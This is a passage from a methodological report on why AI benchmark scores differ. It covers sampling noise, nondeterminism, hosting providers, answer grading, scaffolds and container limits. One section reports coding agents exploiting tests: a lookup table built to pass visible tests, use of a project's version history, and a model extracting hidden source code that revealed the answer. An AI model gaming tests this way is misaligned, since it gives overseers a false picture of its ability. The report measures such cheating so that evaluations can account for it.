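The first term on the right is the run-to-run part. Two models could each average 50% on GPQA Diamond, one by always solving the same half of the questions and the other by having an even chance on every question. The standard error would be 3.6 points for both, but the first model would get the same score on every run, while the second model's score would typically move by a few points.

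When two evaluators give the same model the same questions, question-sampling noise cancels out, so any gap due to chance comes from run-to-run noise. Lambert reports a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, measured during the development of the open model Olmo 3. With that much noise, two single runs would differ by more than 4.1 points only one time in 20. If each evaluator averaged 16 runs, that threshold would drop to about 1 point. A 3-point gap between two such averages would almost certainly have a cause other than chance, even though it is well inside the 8-point margin above.

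Comparing two models on the same questions also removes some of the question-sampling noise, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Wang compared all pairs of models this way on many benchmarks and found that run-to-run noise was usually larger than the remaining question-sampling noise, so averaging more runs helped a lot. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two models near 50% would need a gap of about 12 points to differ significantly if an evaluator treated their single-run scores as unrelated. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

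These smaller margins don't apply when a model is compared with a capability threshold. A threshold is a fixed number, so there is no second model's score to cancel out the effect of an unusually easy or hard set of questions. Extra runs show more precisely how the model does on those 198 questions, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how it would do on similar ones. The exception is a test that covers every task of interest, such as one built from a fixed list of systems that a model must not be able to break into.

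### Noise in long tasks

Agent runs have more chances to diverge, because an early choice affects everything that follows. Bjarnason and colleagues ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts at its problems. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

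That makes many published improvements hard to interpret. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about this many runs of each agent:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 runs, a 2-point difference takes 9, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Small benchmarks also need repeated runs. Vals AI ran each model eight times on each year's AIME, where one question is worth 3.3 points.

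Scores on single tasks can be much noisier. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked three coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each agent 52 times with each of two models. Scores typically varied more between identical runs of one agent-model pairing than between the averages for the six pairings. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. These percentages come from one task and may not apply elsewhere, but safety evaluations that rely on a few attempts at each of a few elaborate tasks could have the same problem.

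### Why temperature zero doesn't fix the answer

Results can vary between runs even with greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely token. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two sets of first attempts at 980 web-development tasks, with the same model at temperature 0 and no difference in the setup that could affect a first attempt. On 113 tasks, or 11.5%, one attempt passed and the other failed. Many of these differences cancel out in the total. If each is equally likely to go either way, the overall score would typically change by only about 1 percentage point.

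The cause is that computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to such a large number. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how server load can change a model's response. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the model adds numbers. The resulting rounding error is tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the response then builds on a different token.

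The company sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were the same. The fix makes the model slower. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

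A difference in wording can determine whether an agent succeeds. In one pair of temperature-0 runs, Bjarnason and colleagues saw a Qwen model write the same 93 tokens and then phrase its next step differently. In one run, it searched a single file and ended with a broken program, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

Hardware matters for the same reason. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested small models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores had a standard deviation of 9 points on the 2024 AIME but 1 point on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Much of the variation on the AIME is therefore due to how few problems it has. That variation disappeared with a more precise number format.

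Even if a model gave the same answers on every run, its score would still include noise from the sampling of questions. When Wang lowered the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 on a code-reasoning benchmark, run-to-run noise shrank but question-sampling noise grew, and the total stayed about the same. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a temperature above zero, with error bars. For most comparisons this is better than a single greedy run, which can look exact because there are no other runs to compare it with.

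### The company that hosts the model

Evaluators usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a company's servers. Epoch AI compared hosting companies, or providers, on GPQA Diamond, averaging four runs. It tested gpt-oss 120B at three effort levels and recent models from the GLM, Qwen and Kimi families. Scores differed between providers for every model, and Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the biggest source of variation for open models.

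Some of the low scores reflect only the rule that unresolved errors counted as failures. But other faults would distort an evaluation even if the evaluator retried every error message:

- Some providers returned empty or cut-off responses before the model had reached its token limit.
- Some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised, and some didn't allow enough tokens for the test at all. Epoch AI dropped the latter.
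- Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting when requests for gpt-oss went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers. The model performed the same at all three levels.

A cut-off response may arrive with no error message, so it's easy to mistake for a wrong answer. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends recording both the advertised limits and the limits that tests confirm. Problems were worse for GLM-4.6, a new model at the time, than for the established Qwen3. This matters because evaluators are under the most pressure to publish in the first days after a release. The software that runs the model can also be at fault. Lambert describes three bugs that kept the success rate of Kimi K2's tool calls below 20%. Fixing them raised it to 99.9% without any change to the model.

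The interface can change a model's score even when the provider makes no mistakes. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI developer, reported that its M2 model scored 87 on a version of tau-bench, where an agent uses tools while talking to a simulated customer, but only 64 when the software discarded its earlier reasoning. M2 reasons between tool calls and relies on that reasoning later. OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which almost every provider supports, had no standard way to send the reasoning back to the model. An evaluator who used that format for every model, to treat them all alike, could therefore have lowered M2's score by 23 points.

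MiniMax published these figures while promoting its own service, so they warrant some caution. The effect also varied widely by benchmark. Keeping the reasoning added 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a test of web research, but only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface.

### Settings to match before comparing two scores

Many mismatches are visible in the responses, so it's worth asking both evaluators for logs as well as settings. If they will share only one thing, the most useful is the number of tokens in each response, which can reveal differences in effort, low token limits and cut-off answers.

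| Setting | Sign of a mismatch | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per question and how they count | A label such as pass@8 or cons@64 on only one score | Pass@k is never below pass@1; consensus usually raises a strong model's score |
| Number of runs averaged | One run on 500 questions can only give a multiple of 0.2 points, so 69.1% is an average or covers a different set | Fewer runs move it randomly up or down |
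| Temperature | Repeated answers are nearly identical for one evaluator and varied for the other | Either direction, depending on the model |
| Reasoning effort | Typical response lengths differ several-fold, or scores stay the same at every effort level | Lower effort usually lowers it |
| Token limit | Many responses stop at the same length without an answer | A low limit lowers it |
| Provider | Empty responses, repeated errors, or text that stops before the requested limit | Faults usually lower it |
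| Interface | Later requests omit the model's earlier reasoning, and the gap is widest on tasks with many tool calls | Losing the reasoning lowers it |

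## Check how the answers were read and graded

Two evaluators can hold identical responses from a model and still publish different scores, because each needs a rule for turning text into marks. Five kinds of rule are common:

- Pattern matching: a program searches the response for text that looks like an answer, such as "Answer: C".
- A required format: the prompt tells the model to give its answer in a set form, such as \boxed{C}, and anything else counts as wrong.
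- Answer probabilities: the model writes nothing, and the evaluator takes the option to which it gives the highest probability.
- A judge model: a second AI model reads the response and compares it with the answer key.
- A test suite: for coding tasks, the evaluator runs the model's code and checks what it does.

### One response, two grades

Berriche and colleagues give an example from CTI-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In one task, a model reads a description of a software vulnerability and writes its CVSS vector, a standard code for the vulnerability's severity. Models are prompted to put the vector on the last line. A model called Primus-Merged wrote "The final answer is:", gave the correct vector, and then added unrelated text about a "course unit".

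One published extractor reads only the last line, so it found no vector and gave the response no credit. Another takes the last vector anywhere in the response, which was correct here. Both rules are reasonable, but across ten models they disagreed on 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them found a vector. The disagreement was 96.5% for Primus-Merged and zero for GPT-5.4, so the choice of rule can change how models compare, as well as their scores.

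RedSage-Bench, another cybersecurity benchmark, comes with three extractors, none of them designated as official. Exact matching requires the whole response to equal the answer key, while prefix matching checks only the beginning. On the same responses, Primus-Merged scored 0.3% with exact matching and 80.0% with prefix matching, because it often gave the right letter and then explained it.

The median difference between scores under these two rules was only 1.3 points. Six of the ten models' scores differed by less than 2 points, but the other four differed by 24 to 80 points. Two rules can also agree on a score far below what a model can reach. GPT-OSS scored 0.1% under both rules, but about 85% once Berriche and colleagues had changed the prompt, the token limit and the grading.

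### The audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Both examples come from the September 2026 audit in which Berriche and colleagues ran 10 models on eight benchmarks totaling 48,662 questions. They identified 15 failure modes, which are recurring features of an evaluation that can change a score when the model's ability hasn't changed. Every benchmark had at least two. The table shows some of the largest effects.

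| Problem | Model and test | Original score | Score after the change | New responses needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation stopped at the first line break, before any answer | Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 0.0% | 85.9% | Yes |
| The token limit was below the host's minimum, so every request failed | GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3% | 81.4% | Yes |
| Exact matching rejected answers followed by an explanation | Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | 0.3% | 80.0% | No |
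| The score left out unreadable answers | Gemma-4, one CTI-Bench task | 100.0% | 0.2% | No |

To get the 85.9 points for Qwen3.6, the evaluators had to remove the stop sequence, allow more tokens, and strip out the model's reasoning before looking for an answer. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% even though it never answered a question, because the grader searched the error messages for letters from A to D and a few happened to match the answer key.

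Where the last column has "No", the evaluators re-scored stored responses, so chance played no part in the change.

Berriche and colleagues then ran all the benchmarks through one standardised pipeline. Nine of the 10 models, all except GPT-5.4, moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. To find out how much of this came from grading, they graded the old and new responses with the same extractor, and also graded the new responses with two different extractors. On the AthenaBench benchmark, the correlation between rankings (1 means identical order) was 0.34 when the responses changed and 0.99 when only the grading changed. New responses caused more reordering than new grading on five of the eight benchmarks, so re-scoring the old responses alone would have missed much of the problem.

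These results probably overstate how much extraction matters for the best models. Several of the models tested are small, specialized for cybersecurity, and often fail to follow formatting instructions. On RedSage-Bench, the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each varied by less than a point across the three extractors. The audit also covered only cybersecurity benchmarks.

### Required formats and parse rates

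A required format makes answers easier to find, but the score then depends partly on whether the model follows the format. Huang, Chen and colleagues' *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) tests knowledge about Taiwan, largely with questions from national examinations. On one civics subject, the same model scored 20.8% when pattern matching was used to find its answers and 93.9% when the prompt told it to put its answer in a box. The pattern matcher once extracted the letter "W", which wasn't one of the options. But the two runs used different prompts, so some of the 73-point gap may come from differences in the responses rather than in how the answers were extracted.

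Next to each score, Huang and colleagues publish the parse rate, the share of responses in which the program found an answer in the required format. If unreadable responses count as wrong, then:

score on all questions = parse rate × score on readable answers

In the cybersecurity audit, Llama-3.3 scored 24.7% on CTI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, but 66.1% of its readable answers were right, which implies a parse rate of about 37%. In the standardised pipeline it scored 65.6%, close to its score on readable answers. But the score on readable answers does not always predict the standardised score. On the same questions, Gemma-4 got 52.9% of its readable answers right and scored 74.4% in the standardised pipeline.

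Until October 14, 2026, OpenTWBench's own leaderboard graded the boxed answer if there was one and otherwise fell back on pattern matching, which was more lenient to models that ignored the instruction to box their answers. A model that boxed its answers on 6% of the examination questions ranked two places above one that did so on 95%. When Huang and colleagues removed the fallback, 185 of the 215 published scores changed, 49 of them by more than ten points.

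The leaderboard now shows the strict and lenient scores side by side. Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, a model tuned for Taiwan, boxed its answer on only 32.2% of the exam questions. It scored 16.5% under the strict rule and 47.9% under the lenient one. The lenient score is a better guide to what the model knows, but the strict score is useful to someone whose software needs boxed answers.

The example in a prompt can change a model's score. An early version of the OpenTWBench prompt illustrated the format with 甲, a Chinese character that labels the first item in a list. Mistral-Large-675B followed the example, answering with Chinese labels instead of letters, and scored 58.2%, the lowest of the models tested. Converting those labels to letters would have raised its score to 83.4%. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the prompt and ran the model again, it scored 83.9%, the highest in the group. The original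 prompt affected only 17 of another model's 60,389 responses.

### Answer probabilities

Evaluators can avoid extracting an answer from the model's text by comparing the probabilities it gives to the option letters. Suppose that after a question the model gives a 20% probability to "C" as its next token, 5% to "A", 3% to "B", 2% to "D" and 70% to "The". The evaluator ignores "The" and records C. If the model wrote a full answer, it would probably start with "The" and might reason its way to a different option.

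On RedSage-Bench, this choice reversed the order of two models:

| Model | Answer probabilities | Generated answers | Standardised pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% | about 87% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% | about 87% |

Gemma-4 led Qwen3.6 by 27 points under probability scoring but trailed by 40 when an extractor pulled answers from generated text. The two models were about equal when a judge model graded responses from the standardised pipeline. Qwen3.6 normally reasons before it answers, which probability scoring doesn't allow, and this may explain its low score under that method. Gemma-4's low score comes from generated answers that the extractor couldn't read. The effect is usually much smaller, with a median of 2.8 points in the audit. Many commercial models can't be scored by probability because their APIs don't reveal the necessary probabilities.

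An early public dispute about grading software concerned MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* confirmed that the leaderboard's software, EleutherAI's evaluation harness, produced scores significantly different from Meta's. A user in the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* blamed a fault in how the harness split text into tokens, and estimated that a later version would raise the models' scores by about 5 points on average.

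### Judge models

A judge model can recognise a correct answer in almost any wording. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, uses one to extract and grade answers. But Epoch AI warns that the choice of judge can change a score substantially.

The effect was small in the cybersecurity audit, where most questions had short, definite answers. GPT-5.4 graded all ten models, including itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the stored responses of nine of them. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored itself 0.22 points higher than Claude did, but it scored Gemma-4, Qwen3.6 and Llama-3.3 lower by about as much, so self-preference can't have mattered much here.

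High overall agreement can hide errors on difficult cases. Berriche and colleagues picked 120 responses that were likely to be hard to grade, and human graders found that GPT-5.4 had judged 113 of them correctly. Its mistakes included giving credit for an answer that the tested model had mentioned but never chosen as its final answer.

The judge also needs a rule for answers that are nearly right. One CTI-Bench task asks which hacking group carried out an attack. Llama-3.3 scored 44% when only the correct group counted and 70% when related groups also earned credit. If two evaluators give their judges different rules, changing the judge model won't remove the resulting difference in scores.

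Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. Huang and colleagues once required three judge models to agree before approving a draft question. Two of them approved 99% and 92% of the questions, while the third approved 36%. The panel must therefore have approved between 27% and 36%, and the third judge made nearly all the decisions. A better check is to plant known errors and count how many each judge catches. When Huang and colleagues tested ten candidate judges this way, every competent one caught all the planted errors, and they disagreed only on subjective matters such as whether a question was interesting.

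### Wrong answer keys

Sometimes a model's correct answer is marked wrong because the answer key has an error. One RedSage-Bench question asks for the total length of an internet data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The correct answer is 52 bytes, but the key gives 60.

Berriche and colleagues looked for wrong answer keys by flagging 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models with readable answers chose the same option and it differed from the key. They checked 998 of these with an AI system that searched authoritative sources, and it judged 238 of the keys to be wrong and 653 to be right. Human reviewers confirmed 46 of 50 sampled decisions. The 238 errors amount to about 0.5% of all the questions in the audit. The true rate is probably higher, because this method misses a wrong key unless at least half of those models chose the same other answer.

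OpenTWBench could check the official answers in a different way, because the Taiwanese government often reuses examination questions. The answers agreed in 99.91% of 31,312 groups of repeated questions, and only two of the 27 apparent conflicts were real. This is reassuring, but the check would miss an error that the examiners repeated every time.

Two evaluators who use the same faulty answer key will usually make the same grading mistakes, so the key is unlikely to explain a gap between their scores. Errors in the key matter more when someone compares a score with a fixed threshold. If 5% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%.

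### When a model passes by exploiting the test

A program can pass every test in a suite without doing its job. *SpecBench* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent instead built a lookup table that matched the visible tests to stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Deliberate tricks like this were rare in that benchmark. More often, a program's features worked separately but failed when the hidden tests combined them.

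On some benchmarks, cheating has been common enough to distort scores. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. They recorded a violation only if they had evidence that the agent knowingly bypassed the task in a way that affected its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, they found violations on 73% of the passed tasks they compared for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. One common way to cheat was to use the project's version history, which CAIS had to block in its own tests.

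These percentages can't simply be subtracted from published scores. They cover only tasks that all the compared models from one company had passed, and a task counted if any successful attempt involved a violation. The models also didn't all have the same access to the internet and version histories. Still, a newer model can score lower because it cheats less. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those.

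METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published results for one model with cheating counted in different ways. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that to find this length, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths.

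METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How cheating attempts count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
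| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Each rule also rests on a questionable assumption. Counting cheating as failure may make the score too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. The best choice depends on the capability threshold. Exploiting a test is little evidence of whether a model can carry out a long research project, but it may be direct evidence of hacking ability, so evaluators should report exploits separately.

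METR used other evidence to decide whether the model was dangerous. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also judged that the model didn't meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

### How to find a grading problem

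These checks need the stored responses, but no new runs of the model.

1. Read a random sample of failures by hand. If a tenth of the failures are grading mistakes, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Reading also shows why an answer was unreadable. Of the 828 responses from Mistral-Large-675B that the grader couldn't read on one subject, 827 contained real answers in the wrong alphabet. On accounting and audit law, by contrast, another model often went back and forth between readings of a statute until it ran out of tokens, and marking those responses wrong is fair. For agentic tasks, read some of the passes too. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them.

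2. Report the unreadable responses separately, so that the shares of right, wrong and unreadable answers add up to 100%. If one model's parse rate is far below the others', assume that something is wrong with the evaluation until the responses show otherwise.

3. Grade the same responses with a second extractor, preferably one of a different kind, such as a judge model alongside a pattern matcher. Read the responses on which they disagree. To explain a gap between two evaluators, use the other evaluator's grader. Suppose one reports 62% and the other 70%, and the first evaluator's responses score 67% with the second evaluator's grader. Grading then accounts for 5 of the 8 points, and the other 3 come from differences in the responses. If the second evaluator has also kept its responses, repeat the test in the other direction, because the split may not be the same.

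## Check the scaffold, the tools and the machines

If a gap on an agentic test remains after the earlier checks, the scaffold is the most likely cause. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The computers that run the test can also change a score, though usually by less.

### What a scaffold does in a coding task

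A language model only produces text, so the scaffold has to carry out the model's requests and send back the results. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into six functions. Suppose the task is to fix code that gets dates wrong in leap years.

1. Context. The scaffold combines the bug report, general instructions, descriptions of the tools and a record of earlier steps, and sends all of this to the model.
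2. Action. The model asks to search the project for the word "leap". The scaffold turns the request into a command and runs it.
3. Observation. The scaffold turns the result into text for the model. It might pass on all 3,000 lines of output or only the first 200.
4. Memory. The scaffold adds the step to the record. When the record gets too long, some scaffolds replace the older parts with a summary, which engineers call compaction.
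5. Control. The scaffold continues, retries after an error, or stops.
6. Limits. The scaffold enforces permissions and any limits on time, steps or money, and hands over the finished code for grading.

A hard task can take more than 100 rounds of this loop. Zhang and colleagues also measure the share of attempts that end normally and leave an answer to grade, right or wrong. If that share is much lower with one scaffold than with another, the scaffold may be cutting attempts short.

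Scaffolds differ at every step. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three widely used ones:

| | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Separate tools for handling, searching and editing files | Separate tools for handling, searching and editing files | Command line only |
| Instructions and tool descriptions sent at every step | 16,600 tokens | 7,000 tokens | 800 tokens |
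| What happens when the record gets too long | Compaction | Compaction | The attempt ends |

Mini-SWE-agent's lack of compaction did less harm than one might expect. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B on 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, 11 of its attempts in mini-SWE-agent ended because the record no longer fit in the context window. Most of those attempts were on problems the model also failed in the other two scaffolds.

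Retries seem to have mattered more. On a larger set of 445 problems, the same model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. In 34 attempts, a response hit OpenCode's length limit and OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue. All but one of those attempts failed. Responses hit Claude Code's limit in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue. Liu and Han then raised OpenCode's limit and reran the 73 problems where this had happened. The model solved 6 or 7 more of them per run, which would add only about 1.5 points on the full set and could be luck, so the length limit probably explains only part of the deficit.

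Limits on time and cost are hard to match because scaffolds express them in different units. *CodeScout* (2026), for example, limited SWE-agent to between $0.75 and $1.00, depending on the model, but limited another scaffold, OpenHands, to 80 steps, and left the other settings at their defaults. A dollar limit gives a cheap model more steps than an expensive one, while a step limit doesn't restrict how much the model writes at each step. Different limits don't always affect the score much, though. Nine of OpenCode's attempts on Liu and Han's hard problems ran out of time, but a much longer time limit changed the number of successes by only one.

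A scaffold can also do the work that a test is supposed to measure. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own benchmark, where an agent downloads trade records page by page and cleans them. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records itself. On one task, all seven models submitted identical data. When the researchers left those jobs to the models, four still got everything right, GPT-4o scored 0.4 out of 1, and the other two scored zero.

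### How far the scaffold moves a score

Much of the evidence comes from the public SWE-bench leaderboard, where teams submit their own combinations of model and scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 submissions for SWE-bench Verified. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median difference between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, appeared with nine scaffolds and scored from 33.6% to 63.4%, a difference of 29.8 points. The scores of the thirty best submissions overall differed by at most 8.8 points.

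These ranges are probably wider than an evaluator would see when switching between good scaffolds today. The submissions date from 2023 to 2025, when some scaffolds were much cruder. Teams also chose and tuned their models and scaffolds together, so a high score may reflect more engineering effort or better access to the model. The gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of scaffolds compared, which partly explains why Claude 3.5 Sonnet's range is so wide. The ranges also leave out more than half of the submissions, which didn't name a single model clearly enough to use.

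Scores also differed between repeat submissions, by a median of 5.4 points across the five combinations of model and scaffold that appeared more than once. The software company EPAM submitted its scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%. A scaffold's name therefore doesn't identify a setup without the version.

Liu and Han's experiment avoids many of these problems because they ran the same models in all three scaffolds and repeated some of the runs. On the larger set of problems, they used four models to make 12 comparisons, each between two scaffolds. Eight of the 12 ruled out a true difference of more than 5 points, at 90% confidence. On the hard problems, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%.

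Large gaps still occur. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5 scores on SWE-Bench Pro of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Sometimes the cause is a poor connection between scaffold and benchmark. Liu and Han mention an earlier study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a complete one. A gap that large is a reason to look for a fault before drawing conclusions about the scaffold's design.

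*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) attributed 53% of the variance in ability across 166 SWE-bench Verified runs to models and 38% to scaffolds. But most of the models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data can't separate the two effects well. Among the 35 runs with enough overlap between models and scaffolds, the model's share was 81% and the scaffold's was 14%, although the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the overlap is much better, the model's share was 88% and the scaffold's was 8%.

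The scaffold's 8% share of the variance understates its effect on scores, because variance is measured in squared units. On Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation among scaffolds was about 30% of that among models. If a model had an even chance of solving a task in an average scaffold, a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise that chance to about 62%. The share is also small because the models in the data range from weak to very strong. Among a few leading models with similar abilities, the scaffold would account for more of the differences.

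### Why a fixed correction doesn't work

If one scaffold added the same number of points to every model's score, an evaluator could subtract those points and compare the results. Often it doesn't, because a scaffold can help one model and hinder another. Statisticians call this an interaction. For models m₁ and m₂ and scaffolds s₁ and s₂, its size is:

[S(m₁, s₁) − S(m₁, s₂)] − [S(m₂, s₁) − S(m₂, s₂)]

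The result is zero if switching scaffolds changes both models' scores equally. Two of the models in Liu and Han's experiment show what can happen when it isn't zero. These are their average scores over two runs on the 45 hard problems:

| Scaffold | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | HY4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 45.6% | 55.6% |
| Claude Code | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| OpenCode | 60.0% | 50.0% |

HY4-Preview leads DeepSeek by 10 points in mini-SWE-agent, the two tie in Claude Code, and DeepSeek leads by 10 points in OpenCode. Moving from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode raises DeepSeek's score by 14.4 points and lowers HY4-Preview's by 5.6, so the effect of the move differs by 20 points between the models (the interaction). If an evaluator had tested only DeepSeek in both scaffolds and subtracted 14.4 points from every OpenCode score, they would have estimated 35.6% for HY4-Preview in mini-SWE-agent.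 It actually scored 55.6%.

This is the clearest reversal in the experiment, so chance probably makes it look larger than it is. DeepSeek's gain from OpenCode on these problems is fairly well established, with a 90% interval of 7 to 23 points, but HY4-Preview's loss is small enough to be due to chance. On the other 445 problems, DeepSeek's scores in the two scaffolds differed by less than 2 points, so a correction that worked on one set of problems could fail on another, even for the same model.

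Liu and colleagues also found interactions between model and scaffold among the leaderboard submissions. EPAM's scaffold scored higher than the Agentless scaffold when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but lower when both used GPT-4o. Six of the nine interactions they tested were statistically significant. Their test accounts for the choice of problems but not for differences between runs, and EPAM's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet were up to 23 points apart.

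Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on tau-bench, the customer-service test. They ran three models in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds, changing nothing else. GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 tasks in the "tool-calling" scaffold but only 6 in "react", a difference of 27 percentage points. It solved one more task than Claude Haiku 4.5 in a third scaffold, "act", and one fewer in "react".

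The test has only 15 tasks, so each is worth 6.7 points. No difference between a model's best and worst scaffolds was statistically significant. When Zhang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tool-calling scaffold, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. The experiment shows that a small test can easily reverse a ranking, but it is weak evidence about which scaffold suits which model. The result for "react" is more consistent, since all three models did worst in it.

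Bulut's analysis suggests that most interactions between model and scaffold are modest. They accounted for 4% to 5% of the variance where models and scaffolds overlapped. When two models were run with the same two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, their order reversed in 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps. Bulut also tried to predict the scores of new combinations from how the model and the scaffold had each done elsewhere, with an average error of 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Using the average of the same model's other scores gave errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points, so adjusting for the scaffold helped little or not at all.

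Running the model in both scaffolds on the same machines is the reliable way to find out whether the scaffold explains a gap. Running each one at least twice helps separate the scaffold's effect from chance. In one round of Liu and Han's runs, DeepSeek scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference, but the gap had been almost zero in the previous round. The test also needs enough problems. By their calculations, a single run of each scaffold on 445 problems would detect a 5-point difference about 80% of the time. With 45 problems, even a 13-point difference would go undetected about half the time.

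### Memory, time and network access

Agents install software and run programs, so they can fail if the computer runs out of memory. Evaluators usually run each attempt in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of the machine. A container has two memory settings: the amount the system reserves for it and the limit at which the system shuts it down. If the two are equal, a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that was going well.

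Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes this problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The company's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors. Anthropic had treated the benchmark's recommended resources as a strict limit, while the leaderboard's provider let containers briefly exceed them.

Anthropic then tested one Claude model with six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit, and kept the scaffold and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the model's score rose by 6 points.

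Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Tripling the resources cut the error rate to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than would be expected by chance, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, the score rose by almost 4 points while the error rate fell by 1.6 points. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, more than 2 points of the increase would have had another cause.

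According to Anthropic, the extra memory let the agent use methods that would otherwise have failed. On a task called bn-fit-modify, some models start by installing several large data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from economical methods to agents that can make use of a large machine. Above roughly three times the recommended resources, this changes what the benchmark measures.

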